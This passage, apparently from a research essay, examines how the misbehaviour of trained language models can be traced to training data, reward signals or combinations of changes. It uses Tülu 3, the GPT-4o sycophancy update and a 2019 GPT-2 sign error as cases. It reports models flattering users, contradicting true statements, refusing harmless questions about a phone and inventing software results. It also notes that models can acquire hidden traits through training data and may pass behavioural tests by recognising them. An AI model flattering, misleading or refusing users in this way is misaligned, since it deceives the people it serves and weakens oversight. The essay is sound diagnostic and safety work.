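3. Keep the highest-scoring prompts found so far.
4. Give each attribute a weight equal to the total score of the kept prompts that have it, and use these weights for the next draw.

Suppose the search has kept two prompts. One scores 90 and has the attributes "formal vocabulary" and "asks for a definition", and the other scores 80 and has only "formal vocabulary". Formal vocabulary then has a weight of 170 and asking for a definition has a weight of 90, so the search draws formal vocabulary nearly twice as often in the next round. A typical search runs for up to 20 rounds, and about 15 searches run in parallel to explore different kinds of prompt.

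SURF found misplaced behaviour in every model tested, including versions of Claude, GPT, Gemini and Grok from late 2025. When asked "Is 5+8=13?", Claude Haiku 4.5 said that this was incorrect and that the correct answer was 5+8=13. Of the 75 prompts that the search returned for each model and failure, 52% made Haiku wrongly contradict the user, compared with 9% for the larger Opus 4.5. These prompts came from a deliberate search for failures, so ordinary users would see far fewer. When Murray and colleagues reworded the most effective prompts 20 times each and sampled 100 responses to each version, most kinds of failure still occurred at rates in the tens of percent.

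With Anthropic's published system prompts in place, the failures became much rarer and harder to reproduce, though they did not disappear. This modestly supports the opposing view, since an engineer who tests only the finished product could miss a fault that training introduced. However, the company can easily remove the system prompt.

### Tracing a behaviour to fine-tuning data

The second tool, TURF, searches the training data for the cause. Murray and colleagues applied it to Tülu 3, a version of Meta's Llama 3.1 that the research institute Ai2 post-trained and released with all its data. First, a language model writes ten short descriptions of every prompt in the fine-tuning data and ten of every response. The tool then converts each description into a list of numbers that represents its meaning, and sorts the prompt descriptions into 25,000 clusters, so that similar descriptions such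 as "informal tone" and "casual register" end up together.

Suppose a user asks for an explanation of mergesort, a sorting method, in ten words or fewer with no code, and the model replies at length with code. One AI judge describes the response without knowing which rule it broke. A second judge, which knows the rule, picks the descriptions most responsible for the failure. The steps are separate because a single judge that knew the rule tended to write useless descriptions such as "didn't follow instructions". TURF then retrieves the 1,000 most similar response descriptions in the training data and counts which prompt clusters go with them. Prompts that mention a programming concept had 847 hits, while prompts in Korean had 3. TURF treats the feature of the user's prompt with the most hits as the suspected trigger.

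Several of Tülu 3's oddities had plain explanations, some of which TURF found and others of which came from simply searching or inspecting the data:

| Feature of the prompt | What Tülu 3 does | What the fine-tuning data contain |
|---|---|---|
| Formal words such as "elucidate" | Writes code that nobody requested | About 2,000 uses of "elucidate", 85% of them in one coding dataset |
| A question about who made an AI model | Sometimes credits Ai2 with other companies' models | 220 prompts about Tülu 3's own identity, out of about 940,000 |
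| Mathematics in LaTeX, a typesetting code | Invents results from software it cannot run | A dataset with LaTeX in 23% of prompts and that software in 65% of responses |
| The phrase "iPhone 13" | Refuses harmless questions about the phone | Several refusals to give the phone's technical details |

The identity example is impressive because 220 prompts are easy to overlook among 940,000. But a hit count alone is weak evidence because TURF does not correct for how common a feature is in the whole dataset. If most prompts were about programming, 847 hits out of 1,000 would mean little. Even a feature with a real association might not be the cause.

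### Retraining without the suspect examples

Murray and colleagues tested causes directly by changing the data and training new models. Their simplest case was Tülu 3's tendency to end solutions to two-part mathematics problems with "I hope it is correct". More than 100,000 training examples showed this pattern, and the phrase appeared in 93% of the responses to prompts with two numbered parts. They trained the new models on different mixtures of the original examples and copies with the phrase deleted. The phrase became more common as the share of originals rose. Models fine-tuned without the phrase never used it, which rules out pretraining as a sufficient cause.

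In the other case, the finished Tülu 3 model denied true claims, telling users that Benjamin Franklin did not invent the lightning rod. Its training data include a dataset called coconot, with about 11,000 prompts that teach the model to question what users say. About 250 of these ask things like when James Watt invented the airplane, and the response explains that Watt did not. The model had learned to deny true claims in the same format. Those 250 examples make up fewer than three in every 10,000 in the training data.

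Removing these examples made the false denials rarer. Keeping them but adding questions about true inventions, with straightforward answers, also helped. Every version of the model still rejected more than 90% of the false claims, so the fixes did not remove the skill the examples were meant to teach.

These results are the best evidence for the view because they come from changing the suspected cause, not just observing it alongside the behaviour. But they also make it harder to identify a single source. Leaving out the rest of coconot, which has no questions about inventors, also lowered the rate of false denials. The 250 examples supplied the format, while thousands of others made the model more likely to contradict people in general. Since adding true examples worked as well as removing misleading ones, one could equally say that the cause was something missing from the data.

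Few people can run such tests, so a claim that a behaviour can be traced usually means that the developer could trace it. Murray and colleagues showed that Haiku 4.5 always said "No" to "Is 2+5=7?" and never did when 2+5 was in parentheses, but they tried dozens of wordings without finding a clear rule. Anthropic does not publish its fine-tuning data, so outsiders cannot use TURF to look for the examples responsible.

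### Preference data and reinforcement learning

TURF attributes a fully trained model's behaviour to its supervised fine-tuning data and ignores later training. After fine-tuning, Tülu 3 went through direct preference optimisation (DPO), which trains the policy on pairs of preferred and rejected responses without a separate reward model, and then reinforcement learning on problems whose answers a program can check. Murray and colleagues measured several learned habits after each stage and found that some grew and others shrank, with no pattern that would have let them predict which. None of the habits vanished, so looking in the fine-tuning data was reasonable. But their retraining tests did not include the reinforcement learning stage, and TURF would trace a habit that began there to the wrong data.

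A developer using DPO can make useful predictions about its effects before training. In *Anatomy of Post-Training*, Bhalla, Loeffler and colleagues (2026) used a sparse autoencoder, a network that breaks a model's internal activity into many features, some of which people can interpret. They measured which groups of features were more active in the preferred responses of an open dataset called Dolci than in the rejected ones, and predicted that DPO would strengthen those groups. The predictions explained about 90% of the variation in what changed across the whole dataset (R² = 0.9), and 58% for habits tied to particular kinds of prompt. They also found that parts of Dolci rewarded compliance with unsafe requests, and the model became easier to misuse after training.

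DPO is probably a favourable case for tracing, since it trains the policy directly on preference data, without a reward model. Even so, Bhalla and colleagues had to look at an earlier training stage to trace one habit. They found that the Dolci preference data encouraged the model to write questionable fan fiction, but after they filtered out the matching examples, DPO still strengthened the habit somewhat. They then found a much larger group of similar examples in the earlier fine-tuning data. Their explanation is that DPO can amplify something the model already does through other, related examples. An engineer who had looked only at the preference data would have found one contributor but missed the larger one.

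Tracing is harder in reinforcement learning because the policy generates its own training data. *Learning from the Right Rollouts* (2026) calls this stage a "critical gap" in data attribution. Nautiyal (2026), in *Which Rollout Taught It That?*, tested existing methods by planting a behaviour with a known cause. Nautiyal first showed a small model ten examples linking the made-up word "frobnitz" to another, "QZXBT". During the first 200 of 1,000 reinforcement learning steps, about half of the responses could earn a large bonus by containing "QZXBT". Nautiyal then checked whether attribution methods could identify the responses that had earned the bonus.

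Most such methods compare gradients. Each training response pushes the model's weights in some direction, and the methods flag a response as a possible source if its push makes "QZXBT" more likely. They found the right responses at more than four times the rate of chance, but ranking training steps by the size of the push alone, ignoring "QZXBT", did about as well, and matched or beat the best method in two of three training runs. The methods had found the steps at which the model was learning rather than the responses that taught it the word. When Nautiyal scored responses one at a time instead, the result could change with a fresh set of responses from the same model.

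The cause could still be found. In an earlier, closely matched version of the experiment, removing the rewarded responses and retraining lowered the rate of the behaviour by 35, 15 and 30 percentage points in three runs. Removing the same number of random responses did not change the rate. Retraining can therefore confirm a suspected cause even when the available scores cannot identify one. The model was very small and the behaviour was artificial. One version of the method, applied to individual words instead of whole responses, gave a consistent signal in all three runs.

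By contrast, OpenAI never had to find the individual responses that taught its model to mention goblins. It compared whole reward signals, and there were presumably far fewer of those than responses. Tracing a behaviour to a component can be feasible even when tracing it to particular pieces of data is not. Tracing also requires adequate records. Nautiyal's training logs stored only short codes computed from the responses, not their text, so the finer analysis had to use newly generated responses.

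### Data with no visible trace

TURF and OpenAI's word search both assume that the training examples responsible for a behaviour resemble it. Subliminal learning is an exception, in which a model with some trait, such as a preference for owls, generates unrelated training data, such as sequences of numbers. A second model that started from the same weights acquires the trait when trained on these data, even after a filter has removed every reference to the trait. *You Didn't Have to Say It like That* (2026) found that traits also pass through faithful paraphrases of ordinary text. A preference for dolphins grew by 19.1 percentage points when the text was unrelated to the preference and by 18.1 points when the text contradicted it.

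Even after creature words are filtered out of training data, the remaining examples might still pass on some of the habit if a goblin-prone model wrote them. This is speculative, since evidence for this effect is mostly limited to pairs of models with the same starting weights, and OpenAI has not said whether its successive models share theirs.

The trait still leaves a record in the weights. Egan, Gilligan-Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Defence against the dark arts of distillation*, recover it without knowing in advance what it is. They have one suspect model generate datasets for several different tasks, fine-tune the same base model separately on each, and record how the weights change. Each task calls for different skills, so the changes that reflect skill vary from task to task, while the trait is present to much the same degree in all of them. The method takes the average change and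 multiplies it by the inverse of a matrix that describes the variation between tasks:

trait direction ∝ S⁻¹ Δ̄

Here Δ̄ is the average change in the weights, and S is the covariance of the changes across tasks. Suppose three tasks change the weights by 1.1, 0.8 and 1.1 along the trait's direction, and by 8, 5 and 2 along the direction of some skill. The averages are 1 and 5, so the average change mostly reflects the skill. The variances are 0.02 and 6, and the changes along the two directions are uncorrelated, so the formula divides each average by its variance. That gives 50 for the trait and about 0.8 for the skill.

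An engineer can then amplify this direction in the model and read the model's output. In tests with animal preferences, the model began mentioning the animal in answers to unrelated questions. Removing the direction suppressed the preference and barely reduced performance on the tasks. Egan and colleagues stress that the formula returns a direction even when there is no trait to find, so a person has to interpret the result. The formula would also miss a trait that the tasks themselves require. For example, if a company trained a model on customer service conversations in which agreeableness helped, sycophancy might count as part of the skill.

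A simpler precaution is to record which model wrote each training example. *You Didn't Have to Say it Like that* suggests that tracking this, and testing the generating model directly, may still work where inspecting the content fails. For GPT-5.5, such a record could have identified fine-tuning examples written by models trained with the Nerdy reward, including those that never mentioned a goblin.

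## The case that some failures have no single source

All the searches described so far began with a list of possible sources, such as reward signals, datasets or versions of a model. On a third view, there may be no single source to find, because several parts can each work acceptably alone but produce misbehaviour together. In that case, even an engineer with perfect records could not trace the failure to one part.

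### What blame requires

Kästner, Kang and Apel (2021) argue in *Feature Interactions on Steroids* that engineers can blame a part only if they know what it should have done. In software, a specification defines this by determining which outputs are correct for any given input.

Their example is a program that prepares tax returns. One module calculates a person's adjusted gross income, a second uses that figure to calculate deductions, and a third writes the return. If the deductions are wrong, an engineer can check whether each module handled its input correctly. If the second module applied the right rules to the wrong income, the fault is in the first. Fixing the first module should never make the whole program less correct, although it may expose a mistake elsewhere that the first mistake had hidden.

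They contrast this with a system that writes captions for photographs, which also has three parts, all of them learned. A detector lists the objects it finds and gives each a confidence score. A language model turns those words into 500 candidate sentences without seeing the photograph. A ranker then compares the sentences with the photograph and picks one. For one picture it picked "A blender sitting on top of a cake", although the picture contained no blender. The detector had reported a blender, but with low confidence. The language model had written an implausible sentence, but placed it only 108th out of 500. The ranker chose that sentence despite the detector's low confidence in the blender, but none of the leading candidates was much good.

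Anyone could read the output of every stage, so nothing was hidden, but there was no standard of correctness for each part. Developers train a captioning model because nobody can write down the rules for a good caption, and they judge it by how often it does well. A detector that got 98% of objects right would be excellent, and its next mistake would not change that, whereas a tax program that got 98% of returns right would be defective. Improving a learned part can also make the whole system worse.

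The flattering assistant presents the same difficulty. In the earlier arithmetic, raters chose flattery 60% of the time and the reward model scored it 0.41 higher. That score is correct as a prediction of the raters' choices but 0.41 too high as a measure of quality. Whether the reward model is at fault depends on which of the two the company wanted it to provide, and the company may never have decided. OpenAI's Model Spec, which describes how its models should behave, discourages sycophancy. We can use that rule to judge that the finished assistant misbehaved, but not to identify which component was at fault.

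Kästner and colleagues do not think learned parts are unique in this respect. Most ordinary software has informal specifications or none, and when a dispute arises, engineers work out what the part should have done. A company could do the same for its reward model by requiring equal scores for two answers that differ only in praise. The 0.41 gap would then violate that requirement. So some standards are missing because nobody has written them.

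### Parts that work alone and fail together

A system may fail even if each part is well specified. Software engineers call it a feature interaction when parts that passed their own tests behave unexpectedly together. The standard example comes from telephone networks, where a call to a busy line can trigger conflicting responses from call forwarding and call waiting.

Kästner and colleagues give another example from the blogging software WordPress. One plugin replaces the text "[:weather:]" with a forecast, and another replaces ":]" with a smiley. If the smiley plugin runs first, it turns the end of the weather code into a smiley, and the weather plugin no longer recognises the code. Tightening the specifications does not help much. If every plugin's specification required the original post as input, nobody could combine two plugins. A specification that covered any change another plugin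 might have made to the post could guarantee nothing about the result.

Interactions through the physical world are harder still. A heater, a ceiling fan and a window controller affect one another through the air in a room, so a full specification of any one of them would have to include the layout of the house. Reward signals are more like these devices than like the plugins, because they all act on the same policy even when they don't read one another's output.

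*Engineering a Safer World* (Leveson, 2011) describes the loss of the Mars Polar Lander as an accident in which every part met its specification. When the spacecraft lowered its landing legs during the descent, the movement produced brief false signals, which were normal for the legs. The software engineers had been told to treat such signals as a landing, so their program shut down the engines too early and the spacecraft crashed. Leveson calls this a component interaction accident, to distinguish it from accidents in which a component fails. She defines failure as not meeting requirements, so a part with no requirements cannot fail.

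However, the lander is weak evidence that such accidents have no traceable source. Leveson notes that the requirements did not describe the false signals or require the software to ignore the leg sensors above 40 metres. The fault was in the design that connected the parts, and one more sentence in the requirements might have prevented the crash.

### Choosing a root cause

Leveson's stronger objection is to the phrase "root cause". An investigator works backwards from an accident and has to stop somewhere. Leveson lists common reasons for stopping: the investigator reaches a familiar kind of event, reaches something the organisation can fix, runs out of information, or finds a politically acceptable explanation. These reasons have more to do with the investigation than with the accident.

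In 1995 an American Airlines crew approaching Cali, Colombia, entered "R" into the flight computer, meaning the radio beacon Rozo. The computer selected a different beacon, Romeo, and the aircraft turned towards mountains and crashed. Leveson gives seven explanations for that one entry, including the pilot's haste, a skipped check by the other pilot, a chart whose label did not match the computer's, poor training and the lack of an international standard. All seven are plausible, and an investigator could stop at any of them.

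Ending the search for causes too early can allow a failure to happen again. When a cargo door opened in flight on a DC-10 in 1972, the manufacturer, McDonnell Douglas, blamed the baggage handler who had closed it. Investigators had recommended changes to the aircraft's design, but the company tried only to stop handlers from forcing the door. In 1974 a cargo door opened on another DC-10, near Paris, and 346 people died.

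In *How Complex Systems Fail* (1998), Cook, a physician who studied safety in medicine and other hazardous work, calls attributing an accident to a root cause "fundamentally wrong". Cook argues that an accident requires several small faults, each necessary but none sufficient alone, and that people look for a single cause because of a social need to blame something specific. Cook also warns that the remedies people add after an accident usually make a system more complex and its parts more dependent on one another, which creates new places for faults and makes them harder to detect. This warning is very similar to the worry that adding learned components to a flawed objective hides the source of misalignment.

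But Cook's treatise is a short list of assertions without data, and its claim about root causes is either too weak or too strong. It is too weak if it means only that every event has many necessary causes. ChatGPT could not have mentioned goblins if its pretraining data had never included the word, but nobody would call including it a fault. If Cook means that several things must always go wrong together, there are counterexamples. Murray and colleagues found that models fine-tuned without the phrase "I hope it is correct" never wrote it, and the researchers did not have to repair anything else.

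Leveson's account of the 1984 gas leak in Bhopal, India, is a better example. The government and the plant's owner, Union Carbide, blamed a worker who had washed out pipes without a safety disc. But managers had also turned off the refrigeration to save money, raised the threshold of the temperature alarm from 11°C to 20°C to allow for the warmer conditions, and halved the maintenance and operating staff. Leveson concludes that if the disc had been in place that day, something else would have set off an accident.

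### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

When an April update made GPT-4o sycophantic, OpenAI blamed a combination of changes. The company typically built updates by testing many small adjustments to training separately, then combining them into a single model and evaluating the result. The April update included changes meant to make better use of user feedback, memory and more recent data. One of them added a reward signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings of ChatGPT's answers.

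Hill and Valentino-DeVries (2025), in *What OpenAI Did when ChatGPT users lost touch with reality*, interviewed more than 40 current and former OpenAI employees. Engineers had built many candidate versions, and those with the best scores for intelligence and safety went into A/B tests, which give different versions to different users and compare the results. Users preferred the answers from one version, known internally as HH, and were more likely to return each day. OpenAI released HH even though the team responsible for ChatGPT's tone thought it was too eager to validate people.

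The rollout began on Thursday 24 April and finished the next day. Users immediately complained about absurd flattery. When one jokingly proposed opening a "soggy cereal cafe", ChatGPT answered that the plan had potential. OpenAI changed the system prompt late on Sunday to limit the damage. On Monday it began restoring an earlier version, which took about 24 hours.

In its post-mortem of 2 May, OpenAI wrote that the changes had together weakened its primary reward signal, "which had been holding sycophancy in check". User feedback sometimes favours agreeable answers and had probably amplified the shift. Memory had made sycophancy worse in some cases, although OpenAI had no evidence that it did so in general. *Sycophancy and the art of the model* (Lambert, 2025) explains why memory is hard to test. Its effects depend on what ChatGPT has stored about each person, so OpenAI would have to invent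 test users who cover the whole range of normal use.

OpenAI failed to catch the worst of the sycophancy because nobody was measuring it. Its offline evaluations, which run a model on fixed sets of prompts before release, covered mathematics, coding, chat and personality, but not sycophancy. The safety tests that could block a launch mostly concerned malicious users. OpenAI did test the combination in A/B tests, but these counted thumbs-up and thumbs-down clicks among their measures. They therefore shared the new signal's bias and partly rewarded the new model for what that signal had trained it to do.

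Some expert testers had felt that the model was slightly off. OpenAI says they did not explicitly flag sycophancy and that some worried more about tone and style. Hill and Valentino-DeVries, citing three employees, report that the tone team had created a Slack channel to discuss sycophancy. If so, staff were discussing the behaviour by name before the release, but the company lacked a measurement of it to weigh against the A/B results.

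### One culprit or several

OpenAI hedged its diagnosis, calling it an "early assessment" and saying that each change "may have played a part". It described no experiment that retrained the model with one change left out. Its first explanation, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o* (2025), published three days earlier, gave a single cause, too much focus on short-term feedback. Hill and Valentino-DeVries also describe a single cause. They report that OpenAI's teams examined what went into HH and found that training had put too much weight on exchanges that users liked.

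Outside critics thought this was obvious. In *GPT-4o sycophancy post mortem*, Mowshowitz (2025) calls thumbs data "a known cause of sycophancy" and quotes Ryan Lowe, formerly of OpenAI, who considers any use of thumbs-up data risky. Lambert suspects that OpenAI trained a reward model to predict the clicks and that this model was too easy for the policy to exploit. Thumbs ratings always come from the person who wrote the prompt, and Lambert quotes the researcher John Schulman, who thinks this arrangement probably results in sycophancy.

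The critics are probably right that the thumbs signal mattered most, but two facts count against treating it as the whole cause. First, Mowshowitz and Lowe took the May post-mortem to mean that OpenAI had never trained on thumbs data before, but in its April explanation OpenAI described such feedback as already part of how it taught its models. If OpenAI had already used the clicks in some other way, the cause would be the new way of using them or the weight it gave them. Second, the version that OpenAI restored, which dated from late March, was also sycophantic. The chief executive, Sam Altman, had complained on X about "the last couple of" updates, which included that version, so some of the sycophancy came before the April changes.

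Adding the new signal and weakening the primary signal may also be the same change. If the weights on all reward signals must sum to 1, giving a new signal a weight of 0.2 reduces the combined weight of the others to 0.8. OpenAI has not explained how it sets its weights. Mowshowitz relays the commentator John Pressman's complaint that the company disclosed too little for outsiders to know what had happened. This is also a problem for critics who are confident about what happened.

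### A joint cause in numbers

An example with invented numbers shows how a combination and a culprit can both be real. A company's reward signals together give flattery a net weight of −0.20, so training discourages it. The company then develops two changes, a thumbs signal and a reward for a friendlier tone, each of which adds 0.15 to that weight. The model flatters in 10% of its responses before reinforcement learning, and it passes the company's test if it flatters less than that afterwards. With β at 0.1, and flattery as the only difference between responses, the formula used earlier gives these results:

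| Changes included | Net weight on flattery | Flattering responses | Test |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neither | −0.20 | 1.5% | Pass |
| Thumbs signal | −0.05 | 6.3% | Pass |
| Friendlier tone | −0.05 | 6.3% | Pass |
| Both | +0.10 | 23% | Fail |

The company can repair the model by removing the thumbs signal, by removing the tone reward, or by keeping both and strengthening the original restraint from −0.20 to −0.35. Each repair brings the net weight to −0.05, so the success of one does not show that the company has found the source. Each also leaves the model close to failing again, since another change of +0.15 would return the net weight to +0.10. Leveson saw the same pattern at Bhopal, where removing one trigger would have left the plant vulnerable to another.

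In this example, the two changes do not affect each other, so their contributions add up. The failure looks mysterious only because the test reports just a pass or a fail. A developer who recorded −0.05 instead of "pass" would know that each change had used up 0.15 of the 0.20 margin, and could predict the failure without training the combined model.

A true interaction is harder to foresee. Suppose a memory feature gives the model access to a user's beliefs, and the thumbs signal rewards agreement with any belief available to the model. Memory alone would not reward agreement, and without memory the model would have few beliefs to agree with. Measuring each change separately would show only small effects, with no warning of the larger combined effect. OpenAI's description of several changes weakening one restraint sounds more like simple addition, but its remark about memory suggests there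 may have been some interaction as well.

### Dividing the blame

Leave-one-out blame measures how much of a failure disappears when one change is removed. Write v(S) for the outcome with a set of changes S, where 1 is a failure and 0 a pass, and N for the full set. Then

blame(i) = v(N) − v(N without i)

In the example, removing either change turns the failure into a pass, so each change receives 1 − 0 = 1 unit of blame. Each is therefore responsible for the whole fault, and the total blame for one failure is 2.

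The Shapley value, which Lloyd Shapley devised in 1953 for dividing the proceeds of a joint effort, avoids this double counting. It is the average change in the outcome when a given change is added, taken over every possible order of adding the changes one at a time. If the thumbs signal comes first, the outcome stays at 0, and the tone reward then moves it to 1. In the other order, the thumbs signal moves it from 0 to 1. Each change therefore receives (0 + 1)/2, or half the blame, and the shares add up to one failure.

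Equal halves may look like the fairer answer, but they discard something a repair team needs. Suppose instead that each change could cause the failure by itself:

| Situation | Leave-one-out blame for each | Shapley value for each | Smallest repair |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both changes needed for failure | 1 | ½ | Remove either |
| Either change enough for failure | 0 | ½ | Remove both |

The Shapley value is the same in both situations, although the repairs differ. Leave-one-out blame tells them apart, even though it misses redundant causes.

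The shares also depend on what the company counts as the outcome. Suppose the thumbs signal adds 0.19 and the tone reward only 0.02. Either alone still passes, with net weights of −0.01 and −0.18, but together they fail at +0.01. The Shapley value again splits the blame equally if the outcome is pass or fail, but it assigns the thumbs signal about 90% of the rise if the outcome is the net weight. Something like this could reconcile OpenAI with its critics, because a failure may require several changes even if one of them accounts for most of the effect.

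The shares also depend on which factors are listed. The original restraint of −0.20 was not a change, so neither measure includes it. If the company counts its failure to strengthen the restraint to −0.35 as a third factor, all three are necessary and the Shapley value gives each a third. The thumbs signal's share falls from a half to a third, although the model is the same. This is the best support for the third view. Which combinations fail is a definite fact, but how much of the failure belongs to each part depends on the chosen measure, outcome and list of factors.

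A team that wants to prevent the next failure may not need to know how much each cause contributed. Leveson cites the safety researcher Haddon, who argued that people should choose the remedies that will most reduce future losses, whatever the relative importance of the causes. For the company, that could mean strengthening the restraint, even though it was the one part nobody had changed.

### Finding joint causes by testing combinations

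A defender of tracing can accept all of this and reply that a joint cause is still a cause. Identifying the two changes and the restraint under which they acted together fully explains why the model flattered, and testing combinations can reveal that joint cause.

*Yesterday, my program worked. Today, it does not. Why?* (Zeller, 1999) gave programmers an automated way to find the changes that broke a program. A new release of a debugging program no longer worked with Zeller's own software, and 178,000 lines had changed since the previous release. The search found the single responsible change within a few hours. Zeller also allowed for interference, in which every change works alone but the full set fails.

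The search splits the changes into two halves and tests each. If one half produces the failure, the search continues inside it. If both pass, the failure must require changes from both, so the search keeps one half in place while it splits the other, and then does the reverse. In Zeller's example with eight changes, where only changes 3 and 6 together cause the failure, the search finds the pair in seven tests, although there are 256 possible subsets. Even if the failure required all eight changes, the search would use fewer than two tests per change.

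A set of n changes has 2ⁿ subsets, which is 1,024 for ten changes and more than a million for 20. An exact Shapley value may require the result for every subset, while Zeller's search would need fewer than 40 tests for 20 changes. But testing one version of a program might take minutes, whereas each test of a reward signal may require training a model. Training also involves chance, so a configuration near the threshold might pass in one run and fail in the next. Running each test three times would bring the total for Zeller's search to nearly 120 runs. If a developer measures the net weight and the contributions are additive, 21 runs are enough for 20 changes, with one run without any changes and one for each change. Checking every pair for interactions adds another 190 runs.

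Zeller's shortcut works reliably only under certain conditions, one of which is that failures are monotone, meaning that once a set of changes causes a failure, adding more changes never cures it. A corrective component violates this condition because it is meant to cure failures. Suppose an update contains three changes that each add 0.15 to the original −0.20, and a sycophancy penalty that subtracts 0.15. The total is +0.10, and the model fails. Any two of the three changes also fail without the penalty but pass with it. If the penalty is third on the list of four, Zeller's search returns the first two changes as the cause. If it is second, the search returns the last two. Either answer leads to a working repair, since removing any one of the three changes is enough, but each leaves out a change that is equally responsible. Here the added correction does make the source harder to identify,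 even for someone who can test any combination they choose.

Good design can avoid some of this difficulty. Kästner and colleagues suggest giving each component a test that it must still pass in every combination. For the signal that penalises flattery, this would be a sycophancy test run on every candidate model, whatever else has changed. They also recommend resolving conflicts by a fixed rule. For example, when several components of a self-driving car propose different speeds, the car can take the lowest. A weighted sum of rewards lacks this safeguard because a high score from one signal can outweigh a low score from another. Scoring each response by its lowest signal would prevent users' thumbs-up ratings from outweighing a low score for flattery. This extends their idea to a case they did not discuss, and it would suppress a bad interaction without identifying it.

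OpenAI could not have searched for the cause of the sycophancy before the release, because that search requires a test that detects sycophancy, and its deployment process did not include one. It promised afterwards to add such evaluations. The rollback took about a day and required no diagnosis, but it removed all the April changes at once, so OpenAI could not tell from the improvement which of them had contributed to the sycophancy.

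## Whether behaviour alone can separate a bad objective from a later fault

The people who complained about GPT-4o in April 2025 had seen only its answers. The answers showed that it flattered its users, but several faults could have caused this. Raters might have rewarded praise, a reward model might have misread sound ratings, or an error in the training code might have undermined both. The three views first differ on how far anyone could narrow down the cause by observing the finished system. A theorem about inferring what people want suggests that observation alone would not narrow it down much.

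### Planners and rewards

Armstrong and Mindermann (2017), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, studied inverse reinforcement learning, in which a program watches what somebody does and tries to work out what they want. People make systematic mistakes, so their actions are an unreliable guide to their wishes. Armstrong and Mindermann therefore split the explanation of a person's behaviour into two parts. The reward, R, gives a number to every action in every situation. The planner, p, turns a reward into a policy, π, which is a complete rule for what to do. The planner includes all the person's skills and biases. An explanation fits the behaviour if

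p(R) = π

They assume the observer already knows the person's policy π perfectly, including what the person would do in situations that have never come up, so observing the person for longer cannot help.

Suppose somebody loses every game of chess. They may want to win and play terribly, or want to lose and play very well. To put this generally, let −p be the planner that treats every reward as its opposite, so that (−p)(R) = p(−R). Then

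(−p)(−R) = p(R) = π

If a planner p maximises its reward, −p minimises it, so somebody who maximises R behaves exactly like somebody who minimises −R. Both explanations predict the same move in every position, but whatever would help the player under one would harm them under the other. More generally, every reward fits every policy π, because there is always a planner that produces π whatever its reward.

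### Why simplicity does not settle the matter

When several explanations fit the same data, scientists usually prefer the simplest. Armstrong and Mindermann measure simplicity by Kolmogorov complexity, the length of the shortest computer program that produces a given object. Reversing two signs adds only a few symbols to a program, so (p, R) and (−p, −R) are almost equally simple. We therefore cannot distinguish what a person wants from its exact opposite by preferring simpler explanations.

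Some absurd explanations are also very simple. The chess player may want nothing and follow a fixed rule. They may want to make exactly the moves they make, in which case they never err. Or they may hate every move they make and always choose the worst one available. Each explanation can be written as a program only slightly longer than one for π. Any explanation has to produce π anyway, so all three are close to the shortest possible.

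A sensible explanation would have to specify which actions were mistakes and how serious they were. For example, irrelevant numbers can change how much people will pay for goods, and the explanation would have to cover why this effect seems stronger for chocolate than for wine. Armstrong and Mindermann argue that such detail makes sensible explanations longer than absurd ones, but offer it as a conjecture.

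One good objection to the conjecture is that human behaviour is complicated, and the shortest program for it might work by describing a person's goals and limitations. The sensible explanation would then be the shortest after all. The argument for the conjecture would also seem to make simplicity useless in physics, since a law could "explain" the universe by merely listing everything that happens, yet few people accept that conclusion. One reply is that a physicist who can predict every event has mostly finished the job, whereas an observer who can predict every action still has to decide which actions were mistakes. Neither objection affects the result about signs, which requires only that reversing two signs adds little complexity.

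People often agree when they judge what someone else wants. Armstrong and Mindermann conclude that people must share assumptions they did not learn from observation alone, such as what counts as roughly rational behaviour. They call these normative assumptions and hope that a few of them, combined with enough data, would be sufficient to infer a person's wishes.

Looking inside the agent can help as well. In their example, Alice calls Bob's bet at poker. She may want his money and think she will probably win, judging by the cards. Or she may want to flatter him by letting him win, and think he has the better hand because he seems confident. She calls in both cases. But if Alice were a program, a reader could see whether it calculated the odds from the cards or from Bob's manner, and whether it called when it expected to win or to lose. This works only if the program's variables represent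 what their names suggest.

### From people to trained models

Developers know more about an assistant than an observer knows about Alice, because they wrote its training code and can keep its reward model. Somebody who has only the assistant's answers is in much the same position as the observer. Suppose the assistant flatters in 87% of its responses. Under the formula used earlier, in which training multiplies the odds of flattery by e^(score gap/β), all of these histories fit:

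| Reward gap in favour of flattery | Training | Flattery before | Flattery after |
|---|---|---|---|
| +0.41 | Maximises reward, β = 0.1 | 10% | 87% |
| +4.1 | Maximises reward, β = 1 | 10% | 87% |
| −0.41 | Minimises reward by mistake, β = 0.1 | 10% | 87% |
| 0 | Any | 87% | 87% |

In the first two histories, the reward favours flattery. In the third, the reward is sound but the code later develops a fault, and in the fourth, the fault came before reinforcement learning. An engineer who knows the starting rate, β and the direction of training can calculate the reward gap from the final rate. Without those facts, the engineer could not work out the gap even from unlimited answers.

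Real testers also see only a small fraction of a model's possible answers. *Alignment Verifiability in Large Language Models* (2026) proves a related result that if a model can recognise when it is being tested, passing a finite set of behavioural tests does not uniquely identify what it would do elsewhere or why it complied.

### A sign error in 2019

*Fine-Tuning Language Models from Human Preferences* (Ziegler, Stiennon and colleagues, 2019) describes an OpenAI model that went through something like the third history. The researchers were training GPT-2, a language model with 774 million parameters, to continue passages from books in a positive and happy way. They told raters to treat sexually explicit continuations as strongly negative, however cheerful. After a change to the code, the model quickly learned to write only sexually explicit text, even when the passage was innocuous.

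The code change had reversed the sign of the reward. This would normally produce gibberish, which is easy to recognise as a fault. But the same bug also reversed the KL penalty. Their account is brief, and it makes sense if "the reward" means the whole quantity that training maximised, which already included the penalty. Write r for the reward model's score and k for the KL penalty's measure of how far a response departs from the original model's habits:

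| Version of the code | What training maximised | Expected result |
|---|---|---|
| As intended | r − βk | Fluent, happy text |
| Whole reward reversed | −r + βk | Gibberish |
| Whole reward and penalty reversed | −r − βk | Fluent text that raters would mark worst |

In the second version, the model earns reward for departing from natural language. Reversing the penalty again restores the pressure towards fluent text but leaves r reversed. The second mistake therefore removed the unnatural text that the first would usually produce.

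The raters had marked explicit text down, but somebody who saw only the output might have concluded that they liked it. The reward model's average score would have distinguished the two explanations, because it would have risen during training if raters had rewarded such text and fallen under the sign error. The researchers were asleep while the model trained and noticed the problem only when it had finished. They suggested giving raters an equivalent of Toyota's Andon cord, which lets any worker stop the production line.

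### Two gaps between the designers and the reward

The sign error left the ratings and the reward model intact. When the fault lies in one of those, engineers need to distinguish three scores for each response. Let U be the score that designers would give after careful consideration, H the score that raters give, and R the score that the reward model predicts. Then

U − R = (U − H) + (H − R)

The first gap is error in the ratings, and the second is error in the reward model. Suppose the reward model gives a response 8 out of 10, and the company asks new raters and a careful auditor to score it:

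| R | H, from new raters | U, from an audit | U − H | H − R | Where the error is |
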